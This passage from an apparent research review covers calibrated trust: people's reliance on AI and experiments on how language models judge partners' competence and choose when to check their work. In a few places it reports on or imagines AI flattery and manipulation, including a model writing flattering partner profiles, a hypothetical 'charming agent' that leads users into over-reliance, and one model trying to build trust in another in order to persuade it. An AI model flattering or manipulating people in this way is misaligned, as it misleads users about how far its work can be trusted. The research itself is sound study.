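Everyday experience can mislead people even when they have something to compare a system with. In *Wearing Trust* (2026), older adults developed rules for when to trust their health wearables, and some judged a reading by whether it matched how they felt. If the feeling is misleading, a reading that matches it can reinforce the error. The logistics experts in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* had worked with an AI planning system for several years and could point out its flaws. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), they had still come to trust it, partly because it was consistent and transparent.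 Calibrated trust requires knowing a system's flaws, but to tell whether the experts' trust was calibrated, one would also have to see whether they checked its plans more carefully where those flaws mattered.

Baumann and colleagues' dataset comes closest to the record a field study needs, because it links each session to the code the programmer finally kept. Users kept 65% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the final code, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean that the agent's work was better or that users looked at it less carefully.

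An automated security scan supports the second explanation. Code from sessions the agent dominated introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code from shared sessions. But the tasks may have differed, and a security scan does not show whether a program does what its user wanted.

To show that trust is calibrated, a field study would have to record whether the user checked each piece of the agent's work and whether that work was correct. Someone other than the user should judge correctness, using a random sample that includes unchecked work. Researchers would also need to know how much harm an error could do. They should follow the same people throughout, keep the early records of those who give up, and note every change of model or default setting.

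Even this record would not prove that people relied on the agent because it was competent. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual test is to vary a system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. A company could do this by giving a new model to a random half of its users a month early, without announcing it. If the new model made fewer errors on only some kinds of task, calibrated users would gradually check its work less on those tasks and as much as before on the rest.

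## Can language models learn how far to rely on a partner?

In the experiments so far, people judged machines. Language models now have to make similar judgements, because they often work in teams with other models or act on advice from people. A model passes on its partners' mistakes if it accepts every contribution, but it gains little from having partners if it checks everything.

To rely on a partner to the right degree, a model must infer the partner's competence from its record, adjust its own reliance to match, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. It can do one of these without the others. It might know that a partner performs poorly and still follow the partner's advice, or become more cautious after a failure but take far more protection than the risk justifies. In tests from 2026, the more capable models mostly changed their reliance in the right direction, but only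 one came close to choosing the best action every time.

### Separating ability from intention

A partner that lets someone down may have been unable or unwilling to help. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used games that make it possible to distinguish the two cases. One was the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A player who hunts a hare gets 2 points whatever the other does. Players who hunt a stag get 5 points each, but only if both choose it.

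In the standard game, a player's choice always succeeds. The researchers gave the opponent, a simple program, a chance of failing at whatever it chose. The model saw both the choice, which was evidence of the opponent's intentions, and the result, which was evidence of its ability. An opponent that hunted the stag and failed was cooperative but incompetent, while one that kept catching hares was competent but uncooperative.

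The best choice depends on both. The expected value of hunting the stag is

value = 5 × chance the opponent cooperates × chance it succeeds

If the opponent cooperates 85% of the time and succeeds 85% of the time, the stag is worth 3.6 points on average, more than the hare. If the success rate is only 15%, the stag is worth 0.6 points on average and the model should hunt the hare.

The second game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. In each game, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played 50 rounds against each opponent. In one condition it reasoned about the history in its own way, and in the other it first wrote a profile of the opponent that rated it from 1 to 7 on four traits related to competence and four related to warmth. In every round, the researchers also asked the model whether the opponent was competent and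 whether it was cooperative.

The table gives the accuracy of its answers as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that missed cases and false alarms both lower. The inconsistent opponents cooperated or succeeded either 15% or 85% of the time, rather than never or always.

| Game | Trait | All opponents, no profile | All opponents, profile | Inconsistent opponents, no profile | Inconsistent opponents, profile |
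|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt | Competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

If half of the opponents were competent, a judge who called all of them competent would score 0.67. Without a profile, the model was hardly better than that at judging competence in the prisoner's dilemma. Writing a profile gave the model no new evidence, so without one it must have been making poor use of the evidence it had.

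In the stag hunt, the profiles barely changed how well the model judged competence but raised its score for choosing the best action from 0.20 to 0.75. So its bad choices without a profile came from misjudging the opponent's intentions or failing to act on what it knew, not from misjudging competence.

Profiles were less helpful when Abdurahman and colleagues switched the opponent's traits after 25 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model judged the new level of competence better with a profile than without one (0.43 against 0.10), but in the stag hunt it did worse (0.59 against 0.71). It often kept proposing the stag for several rounds after the opponent had stopped cooperating, probably in part because it had been instructed to look for dominant patterns and not to react to isolated events. A judge who counted every round equally would have adapted even more slowly, describing the old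 opponent until the last round.

These results come from one small model, and stronger models may need less help. In preliminary tests with o3, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, profiles helped less, partly because o3 already did so well. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, villagers played by o3 won 99% of the time without profiles.

The quality of the profile also matters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tended to write generic, flattering profiles. It gave a seller that never moved from its opening price 4 out of 7 for adaptability, while Qwen3-8B gave the same seller 2. GPT-4o-mini's score in Werewolf rose from 25 to 30 with its own profiles, and to 36 with Qwen's.

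### Using a peer's record

A language model can see a peer's record and still almost ignore it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small models that answered mathematics and programming questions after seeing two peers' answers. The models also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong.

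The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct answers, then swapped the reliable and unreliable peers' roles on the test questions. A model that relied on the peers' past records should have copied the formerly reliable peer's mistakes. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could see the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose slightly in programming. The model had learned to compare the current answers and largely ignored who gave them.

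That is sensible if the model can tell which answer is right, but it often could not. When both peers gave wrong answers, its accuracy dropped to 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in programming, compared with about 64% on each for a version trained without peers.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. First, the model sees only the record and writes a profile of the peers. Then it sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the record. During training, it earns one reward for naming the most reliable peer and another for answering correctly. When the model saw the peers' answers without their reasoning, this method raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% in programming. Offering both rewards without splitting the task lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

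In harder tests, models had to name the most reliable of four peers, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time. On a general-knowledge test, every model tested was right at least 86% of the time when it saw only the peers' answers. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 were right between 85% and 93% of the time without special training, but two small Qwen models reached only 40% and 53% even after training.

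The small models probably did worse because the record listed the peers' earlier answers but not the correct ones. A model had to judge for itself whether those answers were right, so it could recognise an expert only if it knew something about the subject. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had a similar problem when they judged advisers without feedback.

Once models used the record, they became vulnerable to a trusted peer's mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% on the general-knowledge questions when it answered alone and 96.7% with the two-step method, but only 46.7% when the reliable peer suddenly gave wrong answers.

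The peer's record partly justifies this deference, even though it looks gullible. A judge who starts at 50%, with a prior worth two trials, would give a peer with five correct answers out of five an 86% chance of being right next time. That is almost the same as Gemini's own accuracy, so when the two disagree, each is about equally likely to be right. If Gemini gave way to a wrong peer in half of the cases where it would have been right alone, it would score about 43%. GPT-5-mini gained less from the peer's help, rising from 80% alone to 85.6%, but it also lost much less when the trusted peer failed, falling to 81.1%.

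How much a model should rely on a source depends partly on the model. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the more competent a model is, the more reliable a source must be to be worth consulting. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the nine models in that study.

Developers can also keep a record of each adviser's reliability outside the model. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a Bayesian memory that does this. Its reliability estimates fell, as they should, when six advisers received more and more misleading information. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that even models that reason very well about a task can be swayed by bad advice. It proposes a system that evaluates the recommended action separately and keeps a running Bayesian estimate of the adviser's intentions.

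### Checking less as trust grows

Naming a reliable partner is easier than taking a risk on one. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust through checks that carry a penalty, in a game where four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows only the part from its own arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

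In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still in the game, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps what is left only if it escapes, so it has a reason to avoid checking but also a reason not to trust blindly.

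Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a program whose reliability Chen controlled. Some models check more than others whatever their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, reliable teammate | Reduction | Memory, teammate failed in game 1 |
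|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer checks, but it had made few to begin with, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop is statistically significant. Each of these figures comes from only five runs, and newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

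The reduction came mostly from models checking copies of themselves less often. Without memory, only about 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks and 7% of GPT-5.1's were on the scripted teammate's puzzle, or about 0.1 and 0.2 checks per game. Even if these two models had stopped checking that teammate altogether, that would account for less than a tenth of their reduction. The measure therefore reflects trust in a team that works well more than trust in one member of it.

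The teammate's record still affected how much the models checked. When the teammate failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did without memory. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 checked more than they had with a perfect teammate but less than they did without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked almost exactly as much as it had with the perfect teammate, so the single early failure seems not to have changed its overall level of trust.

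### Failure, clustering and recovery

Failures can also reduce trust that has already formed. When the teammate was reliable for three games and then failed in the next two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when the teammate never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages exclude games in which the teammate was wrong, so the increase shows lasting caution and not just a reaction to a visible problem.

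Models also differed in whom they checked. After the single early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks evenly. Agents never saw the teammate's error directly and had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death, so concentrating checks on that teammate shows that a model had worked out which one failed.

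Chen reports that two failures close together caused more lasting suspicion than two failures far apart. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the teammate when it had failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when it had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. But the timing of the failures hardly changed the total number of checks. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game when the failures were close together and 2.11 when they were far apart, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27.

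Part of the difference comes from which games the averages include. When the failures were in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average came before the second failure. If the models had behaved in those three games as they did after a single failure, and in the other six as they did after two failures in a row, Sonnet's share would have been about 46% and Opus's about 43%. This would explain more than half of the gap for Opus but only about a third for Sonnet.

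The remaining difference is hard to explain with either of the simple ideal judges. A judge who counts failures would treat two failures in a row the same as two scattered ones, and a judge who gives extra weight to recent results would be more suspicious when the last failure came later. Chen suggests that models carry their trust from game to game as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "this teammate is unreliable" and two scattered ones do not. This is plausible because the models did carry a written summary between games.

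Trust also recovered more slowly than it formed. Most models did not return to their lowest level of checking within 11 games of an early failure. This is not evidence that they give failures too much weight, because a Bayesian judge would also recover slowly. A judge that starts with an estimate of 50% and a prior worth two trials needs eight successes in a row to reach 90%, and 17 after a failure on the first trial.

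GPT-5.1, which checked least with a reliable teammate, also earned the most coins in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest, and in the conditions with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. This does not prove that GPT-5.1 trusted its teammate the right amount, because the game's penalty for hesitation is heavy. With a milder penalty for waiting, or a harsher one for a wrong password, a more cautious model could do better. Chen did not calculate the best policy, so the experiment shows that models changed their reliance but not whether they changed it by the right amount.

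### Choosing the best action

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or take over. Because the instructions state every probability and cost, Chu and Huang could calculate the best policy exactly, by working through every possible course of events to find the action with the lowest expected total cost.

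In one scenario, the model has to get three jobs done. The first and third are of type X and the second is of type Y. For each job, the model can use a partner or a backup. It loses no points for using the partner unless the partner fails, in which case it loses 4, 8 or 12 points, depending on the job. The backup never fails, but the model loses 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5 points for using it. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or bad.

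Suppose the model delegates the first job. The result affects what it should do with the third.

| First job | Chance the partner is good at X | Same chance after the update | Chance it succeeds at the third job | Expected loss from delegating the third job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.5% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 3.18 |
| Failure | 25% | 35% | 51% | 5.88 |

The model can buy a backup for the third job for 3.5 points, so it should delegate that job if the partner succeeded at the first job and buy the backup if the partner failed. The result of the second job should make no difference, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X.

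Regret is the extra expected cost of an action compared with the best one available, assuming the best choices afterwards:

regret = expected total cost after this action − expected total cost after the best action

The model's expected total cost is 6.63 points if it starts by delegating and 7.54 if it starts by buying the backup, so buying the backup first has a regret of 0.91. Regret depends on what the model could have known when it chose, which means a model that delegates and is unlucky still has a regret of zero.

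The next table shows how seven models did. Average regret is a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions available. The last two columns count mistaken purchases of tests and good first choices in scenarios where learning about the partner was worth an early sacrifice.

| Model | All three decisions right | Average regret | Unneeded tests bought, out of 32 | Learning chosen over immediate savings, out of 15 |
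|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of them. These percentages understate how well the weaker models made single decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 85% on single decisions, but three independent decisions at that accuracy would all be right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B also failed some scenarios because the scoring program could not read their answers. Each model attempted each scenario once, and developers have since released successors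 to most of the seven.

Most models responded to the evidence, but not always with the best choice. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened earlier or in how the partner worked. The model should change its choice between the two histories in some pairs and keep it in others. Sonnet did this correctly in all 36 pairs, but made the best choice in both histories in only 31.

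In one of these pairs, the model hires a partner for two more jobs after seeing one result. The basic contract is best after a success, and the performance contract, which costs more but can bring extra effort, is best after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after a success and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they paid for too much both times.

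Better inference alone might not prevent such mistakes. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, so the models only had to choose an action. Across decisions with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can still choose the wrong action when it is told how good its partner probably is.

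### What a test is worth

The simple checking rule from the beginning assumed that a check finds an error in time to prevent harm. Many tests in these scenarios only provide information about the partner, so they help only if the result could change a later decision. The value of such a test is

value of test = expected later cost without it − expected later cost with it

where neither cost includes the price of the test. The model should buy the test only if its value exceeds its price.

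The scenario with three jobs shows where this value comes from. If the model doesn't know the first job's result, delegating the third job has an expected loss of 3.94 points, so it should buy the backup for 3.5. If it knows the result, it should delegate after a success and buy the backup after a failure, which lowers its expected cost for the third job to 3.27. Knowing the result saves 0.23 points on average. If the backup cost only 3 points, knowing the result would be worth nothing, because the model should buy the backup either way.

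In another scenario, a team working with an archive can test a junior source before using it. The test costs 0.30 but lowers the expected later cost by only 0.046. Buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, a regret of 0.254. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

The archive test had some value, but many others had none. In the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, models bought 108 tests, and for 61 of them, no result would have changed the best decision.

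A few models also failed to test when they should have. In the 42 scenarios where testing was the best choice, Haiku skipped the test eight times and Qwen3.8 27B five times. Haiku tested too often in some scenarios and too little in others, so telling it to test more, or less, would not solve the problem.

This complicates the use of costly checking as a measure of trust. A model that buys a worthless test may judge its partner correctly but overestimate what the test can reveal. Chen compares each model with itself, which controls for a constant tendency to over-check but does not show whether the remaining checks were worth their price.

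### Learning from ordinary work

A model can also learn about a partner by choosing how to divide the work. In one scenario, it chooses a shipping route with help from two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But if the model reserves both and the shipment succeeds, it learns only that at least one adviser was right, whereas relying on one lets it learn whether that adviser was right and use this in later rounds. Over all three rounds, starting with one adviser has an expected cost of 8.681, compared with 9.282 for starting with both.

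The benchmark has 15 scenarios like this, in which the cheapest first action is not the best one. Sol chose the best action in all 15. Sonnet chose the cheapest in 14, and Haiku chose it in all 15.

Seven of the 15 scenarios had matching versions in which the model could openly buy similar information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but made the wrong first choice in all seven original versions. It seems to have recognised a chance to learn when the instructions labelled it as a check, but missed it when it came as part of ordinary work.

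When models help a partner improve, they can make a related mistake by choosing the bigger improvement over the one that later work will use more. In an assembly task, Sonnet could support one of two parts of the work, at the same cost. Support would raise the success rate from 55% to 78% on the first part, or from 69% to 85% on the second. Sonnet chose the first, but later jobs depended more on the second. Supporting the second part would have reduced the expected total cost from 14.3 to 12.4.

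### Sources declared to be wrong

Small models can fail at a much simpler problem, in which they are told how accurate a partner is and don't have to learn it from a record. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, showed them the answer of a "predictor", and told them how often the predictor was right. When the predictor was wrong, it was equally likely to have picked any of the three incorrect options.

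An ideal reasoner would update the odds of the predicted option with the rule

new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

where r is the declared accuracy. The 3 is there because a wrong predictor spreads its choices over three options. At 25%, the predictor is only guessing, so the odds should stay the same. Below 25%, its choice is evidence against the option. A predictor that is right 0% of the time rules the option out completely.

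The table shows how often each model chose the predicted option. The ideal figures are approximate averages for options whose starting chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, much as they were in the experiment.

| Declared accuracy | Ideal reasoner | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 22% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
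| 50% | 68% | 87% | 72% |
| 95% | 94% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models moved strongly towards a source that the instructions described as always wrong. Qwen adjusted somewhat to the declared accuracy, and its reliance on a very good predictor was close to ideal. Gemma treated a perfect predictor and a hopeless one almost the same, so it relied far too much on bad sources and too little on good ones.

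Both models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought the answer was "not" that option. But they struggled to infer that an option is wrong when a source that is always wrong predicts it. They also moved slightly towards options suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift would raise an option's chance from 50% to about 61%. Warnings not to trust a quoted source weakened its influence but did not remove it.

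Training may teach models to follow hints regardless of their source. Guo and colleagues tested this in a tiny artificial model that received hints from an informative source and a worthless one. After they rewarded the model equally for following either source, the worthless source substantially influenced its answers. This shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

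The two models have about 2 billion parameters each, a small fraction of the size of leading models. The researchers chose small ones because they needed hundreds of answers to each question. Larger models would probably do better, since those in Chu and Huang's scenarios had to use stated probabilities and mostly chose well. But the models in those scenarios had to decide what to do about a partner, while these questions included a suggested answer. A larger model could calculate a partner's reliability correctly when asked and still shift its answer towards a suggestion from a source it has no reason to believe. Giving the strongest models the same questions, with declared accuracies from 0% to 100%, would show whether this happens.

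## How could judgements of competence be used to test social intelligence in machines?

When a language model works with a partner, each has to judge how competent the other is. Either judgement could be used to test social intelligence, the ability to understand other agents and act well with them. Existing tests of machines make little use of these judgements.

### What existing tests measure

In *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) trace the term "social intelligence" to early twentieth-century social scientists who thought it important to teach children to understand social situations. In the 1920s, researchers began to distinguish skill with people from skill with ideas and skill with objects.

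The review divides social intelligence into six abilities. Social perception is picking up relevant signals, such as tension in someone's posture. Social knowledge is knowing facts and norms, and social memory is retaining what one has learned about oneself and others. Social reasoning is drawing inferences from all this. Social creativity is imagining how a situation might have gone differently, and social interaction is taking part in an exchange where each side adjusts to the other. Someone who judges a partner's competence over many encounters needs several of these abilities, especially memory.

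Mathur and colleagues found that research on machines has focused on split-second signals and short interactions, with much less work on anything that takes hours, days or years. Their review's search found 3,257 papers from 1979 to 2023. Early programs followed hand-written rules for dialogue and cooperation. Later ones learned to predict things like laughter or emotion from labelled recordings, and researchers have recently tested language models with written questions or videos.

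Two benchmarks from 2021 adapt experiments on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. A model passes if the same events surprise it. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) shows a model eight short trials in which a simple shape moves around a grid. In one task, the shape always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the model should be more surprised if the shape goes to the old location than if it goes to the same object as before. Other tasks test whether the model ties a preference to a particular agent, understands that obstacles limit what agents can do, and recognises that an agent fetches a key only to reach something else.

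*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses three-dimensional animations and shows a model one to four videos before each test. In one task, an agent climbs a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but not another. The model should infer that the agent prefers the first object.

Both benchmarks cover goals, preferences and efficient action. BIB comes closest to testing judgements of competence when it shows an agent that takes roundabout paths with nothing in its way. An observer should have no firm expectation about what this agent will do next. But neither benchmark tests judgements of how often an agent succeeds at what it attempts, or whether it is getting better.

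Newer tests involve more interaction. According to *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026), the benchmark SOTOPIA has models play characters with social goals, and Lifelong SOTOPIA extends this to longer histories. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests role-playing and reasoning about mental states and behaviour, and uses paid, trained annotators to compare models' responses. *From Vision to Interaction* (2026) notes that most tests with images or video still treat the model as an observer, while most interactive tests take place almost entirely in language.

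*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a competition with 944 agents and four games. In one game, two players secretly divide troops between battlefields over several rounds, so each has to learn how their particular opponent plays. This is closer to judging a partner through experience, but the players learn an opponent's strategy rather than how much to rely on a partner's work.

### Asking people

The easiest test would be to ask people whether a machine seems socially intelligent. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, and 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence. Participants also described in their own words what made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would convince them that one was.

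| Ability | Share of participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Managing the flow of a conversation | 36% |
| Communicating like a human | 31.5% |
| Understanding the current situation | 30% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27% |
| Doing tasks well | 23.5% |
| Remembering things across sessions | 12% |
| Building trust | 3% |

Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned competence, but few mentioned anything that takes more than one conversation to observe. Only 3% mentioned trust, which probably understates how much it matters to them. Their answers to a direct question about whether agents build rapport and trust had a correlation of 0.53 with their overall ratings of social intelligence. The correlation was slightly higher for whether agents are pleasant and sociable (0.56), and highest for whether they respond well to emotion (0.64).

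These participants first read a definition of social intelligence, which may have shaped their answers. Still, the results suggest that ratings would mostly reflect an agent's manner in conversation. A test based on what people do with the agent's work would depend less on first impressions.

### The partner test: people judge the machine

In a partner test, people work with an agent many times, and the agent's score depends on how closely their reliance on it comes to match its competence. This tests the agent as well as the people, because an agent can make itself easier to judge by saying when it is unsure, showing how it reached an answer, or warning that a task is unlike those it does well. To do this efficiently, it has to work out what its user already believes.

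The test needs a comparison group that gets the agent's answers through a plain interface with no conversation. If people judge the agent's competence more accurately than the interface's, the difference must come from how the agent behaved. An agent also can't raise its score by failing obviously, because the interface would give the same bad answers and be just as easy to judge.

Suppose an agent gets 95% of routine tasks right but only 70% of unusual ones. As in the earlier checking example, people lose 1 point for each check and 10 for each uncaught error, so they should accept the routine work and check the unusual work. Over 100 tasks of each kind, they would lose 150 points this way. The table gives invented results for the last part of a session, after people have had time to learn.

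| | Routine work accepted unchecked | Unusual work accepted unchecked | Points lost | Points lost beyond the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interface | 60% | 40% | 250 | 100 |
| Charming agent | 90% | 80% | 315 | 165 |
| Candid agent | 90% | 10% | 175 | 25 |

The candid agent, which tells people when a task is unfamiliar, saves them 75 points compared with the plain interface. The charming agent loses them 65 more points than the plain interface does. People accept half of the work from both the candid agent and the plain interface, so total reliance would not show the difference between these two.

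A researcher should also vary the agent's competence, for example by giving some people a version that makes more errors. Those people should rely on the agent less, especially for the tasks it does worse than the original version.

Partner choice would provide a second score. At the end of the session, people would choose to do another set of tasks with the agent, with the plain interface or alone, and their pay would depend on the results. The two scores should stay separate, because people in the Coins game preferred partners who seemed warm, whether or not they were skilled. Adding the scores together would let an agent make up for misleading people by seeming warm.

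### The judge test: the machine judges its partners

In a judge test, the machine takes the player's role in Brockbank and colleagues' ball game, with the same four types of partner and the same matched-error trials. It also predicts how likely the partner's next suggestion is to be right.

Researchers can control this experiment better with a language model than with people, because they can write the model's history and so rule out differences in practice at the task. They can give two copies of the model the same launches and landings and change only the partner's suggestions. If the copies then respond differently to the same 16-degree error, the partner's record must be the cause.

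Matched-error trials also no longer have to be rare. After every round, a researcher can copy the model's history, add a matched-error trial to the copy, record the model's response and discard the copy. This tests the model's opinion without changing the original history.

The task must be hard enough for the model to need help. If its own predictions had a spread of only 2 degrees, the precision rule would give the reliable partner a weight of about 0.04 and the unreliable one almost none. On a matched-error trial, the model would move the paddle 15.4 degrees with the good partner and 16.0 with the bad one, a difference too small to show much about what it has learned. Hiding part of the launch would make the model's own predictions less precise, so it should rely more on the reliable partner.

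Some earlier work has tested parts of this design. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes an agent trained on a cooperative task of preparing ingredients, with partners who made random moves at different rates. The researchers then tested the agent with six new partners. Three made random moves at most 10% of the time and three at least 90% of the time. The agent could see only its own square, so it had to infer its partner's skill indirectly, and the researchers expected it to do more of the work when the partner was weak. But each partner's skill was fixed. When Abdurahman and colleagues switched a partner's traits halfway through a game, models that wrote profiles of the partner were slow to adapt, so it is worth including partners who improve or worsen.

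The partners could also be people. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman note that people use trust to decide whom to help and whom to ask for help, and argue that an artificial teammate should be able to assess its human teammates too. Simulated partners are better for a first test, because the researcher knows exactly how good they are.

### Measuring a model's trust

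A model's answer about how much it trusts each partner may have little to do with what it does, although asking would be simpler. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had one copy of a model try to win the trust of another. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Some pairs chatted for a few turns to build rapport. Other models read a friendly conversation written in advance, or received instructions that described a long collaboration.

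The researchers then measured trust with an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, a set of investment games with budgets of up to $100,000, and a persuasion test. In the persuasion test, they measured how often the model changed its answer to a contentious question after reading an argument against it. The argument was the same every time, so any change in its effect came from the attempt to build trust.

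Measures of the same kind gave similar results. For example, methods that made models easier to persuade about politicians also made them easier to persuade about other questions. But correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. Friendly conversation combined with instructions to trust helped most with persuasion and least with investment.

These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a model with high trust on one measure has low trust on another. The attempts to build trust also gave the models no evidence of the partner's skill. Measures of competence-based trust might agree more closely, because they would all depend on the same record. To check this, a judge test could record the model's forecasts, its use of suggestions and its spending on checks, then compare how each measure ranks the four partners. If the rankings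 differ, the model's actions are the better guide to how it would treat a partner in real work.

### When people and the benchmark disagree

A researcher would compare the machine's judgements with those of people in the same game and with the Bayesian benchmark. These two standards will often differ, since people tend to update conservatively, and neither is right for every purpose.

When a machine has to decide whether to accept a partner's work, it needs an accurate estimate of the partner's competence, so its estimate should be close to the benchmark. To anticipate what a user will think, a machine needs to know how people judge competence. Shu and colleagues make a similar point about goals, arguing that even a machine with a good, non-human way of reasoning must predict human intuitions to interact well with people.

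The judge test can therefore include two questions after each round: how likely the partner is to succeed next time, and what estimate a typical person would give after seeing the same record. Suppose the benchmark falls from 70% to 64% after a failure, while people lower their estimate only to 67%. A machine that answers 64% to the first question and 67% to the second has judged both the partner and the people correctly. If it answers 67% to both, it may have copied a human bias without recognising it as one.

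People may also disagree with the benchmark because it is based on wrong assumptions. In the last block of the ball game, a benchmark that counts every round equally would put the improving partner's success rate at only 39%, although the real rate is about 80%. People who rated the partner at 60% would be far from that benchmark but more accurate than it.

The researcher knows each partner's true ability, and so can check whether people's forecasts or a benchmark's are more accurate. Everyone should first get the same information about how partners are chosen, for instance that each of the four types makes up a quarter of them. A benchmark that uses this information correctly will make the best possible forecasts on average. If people or machines do better over many partners, the benchmark has a mistake that the researcher should correct before scoring anyone. If people do worse, the difference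 is human error, and a machine should not earn credit for accuracy by making the same error.

### Can an agent win by charm?

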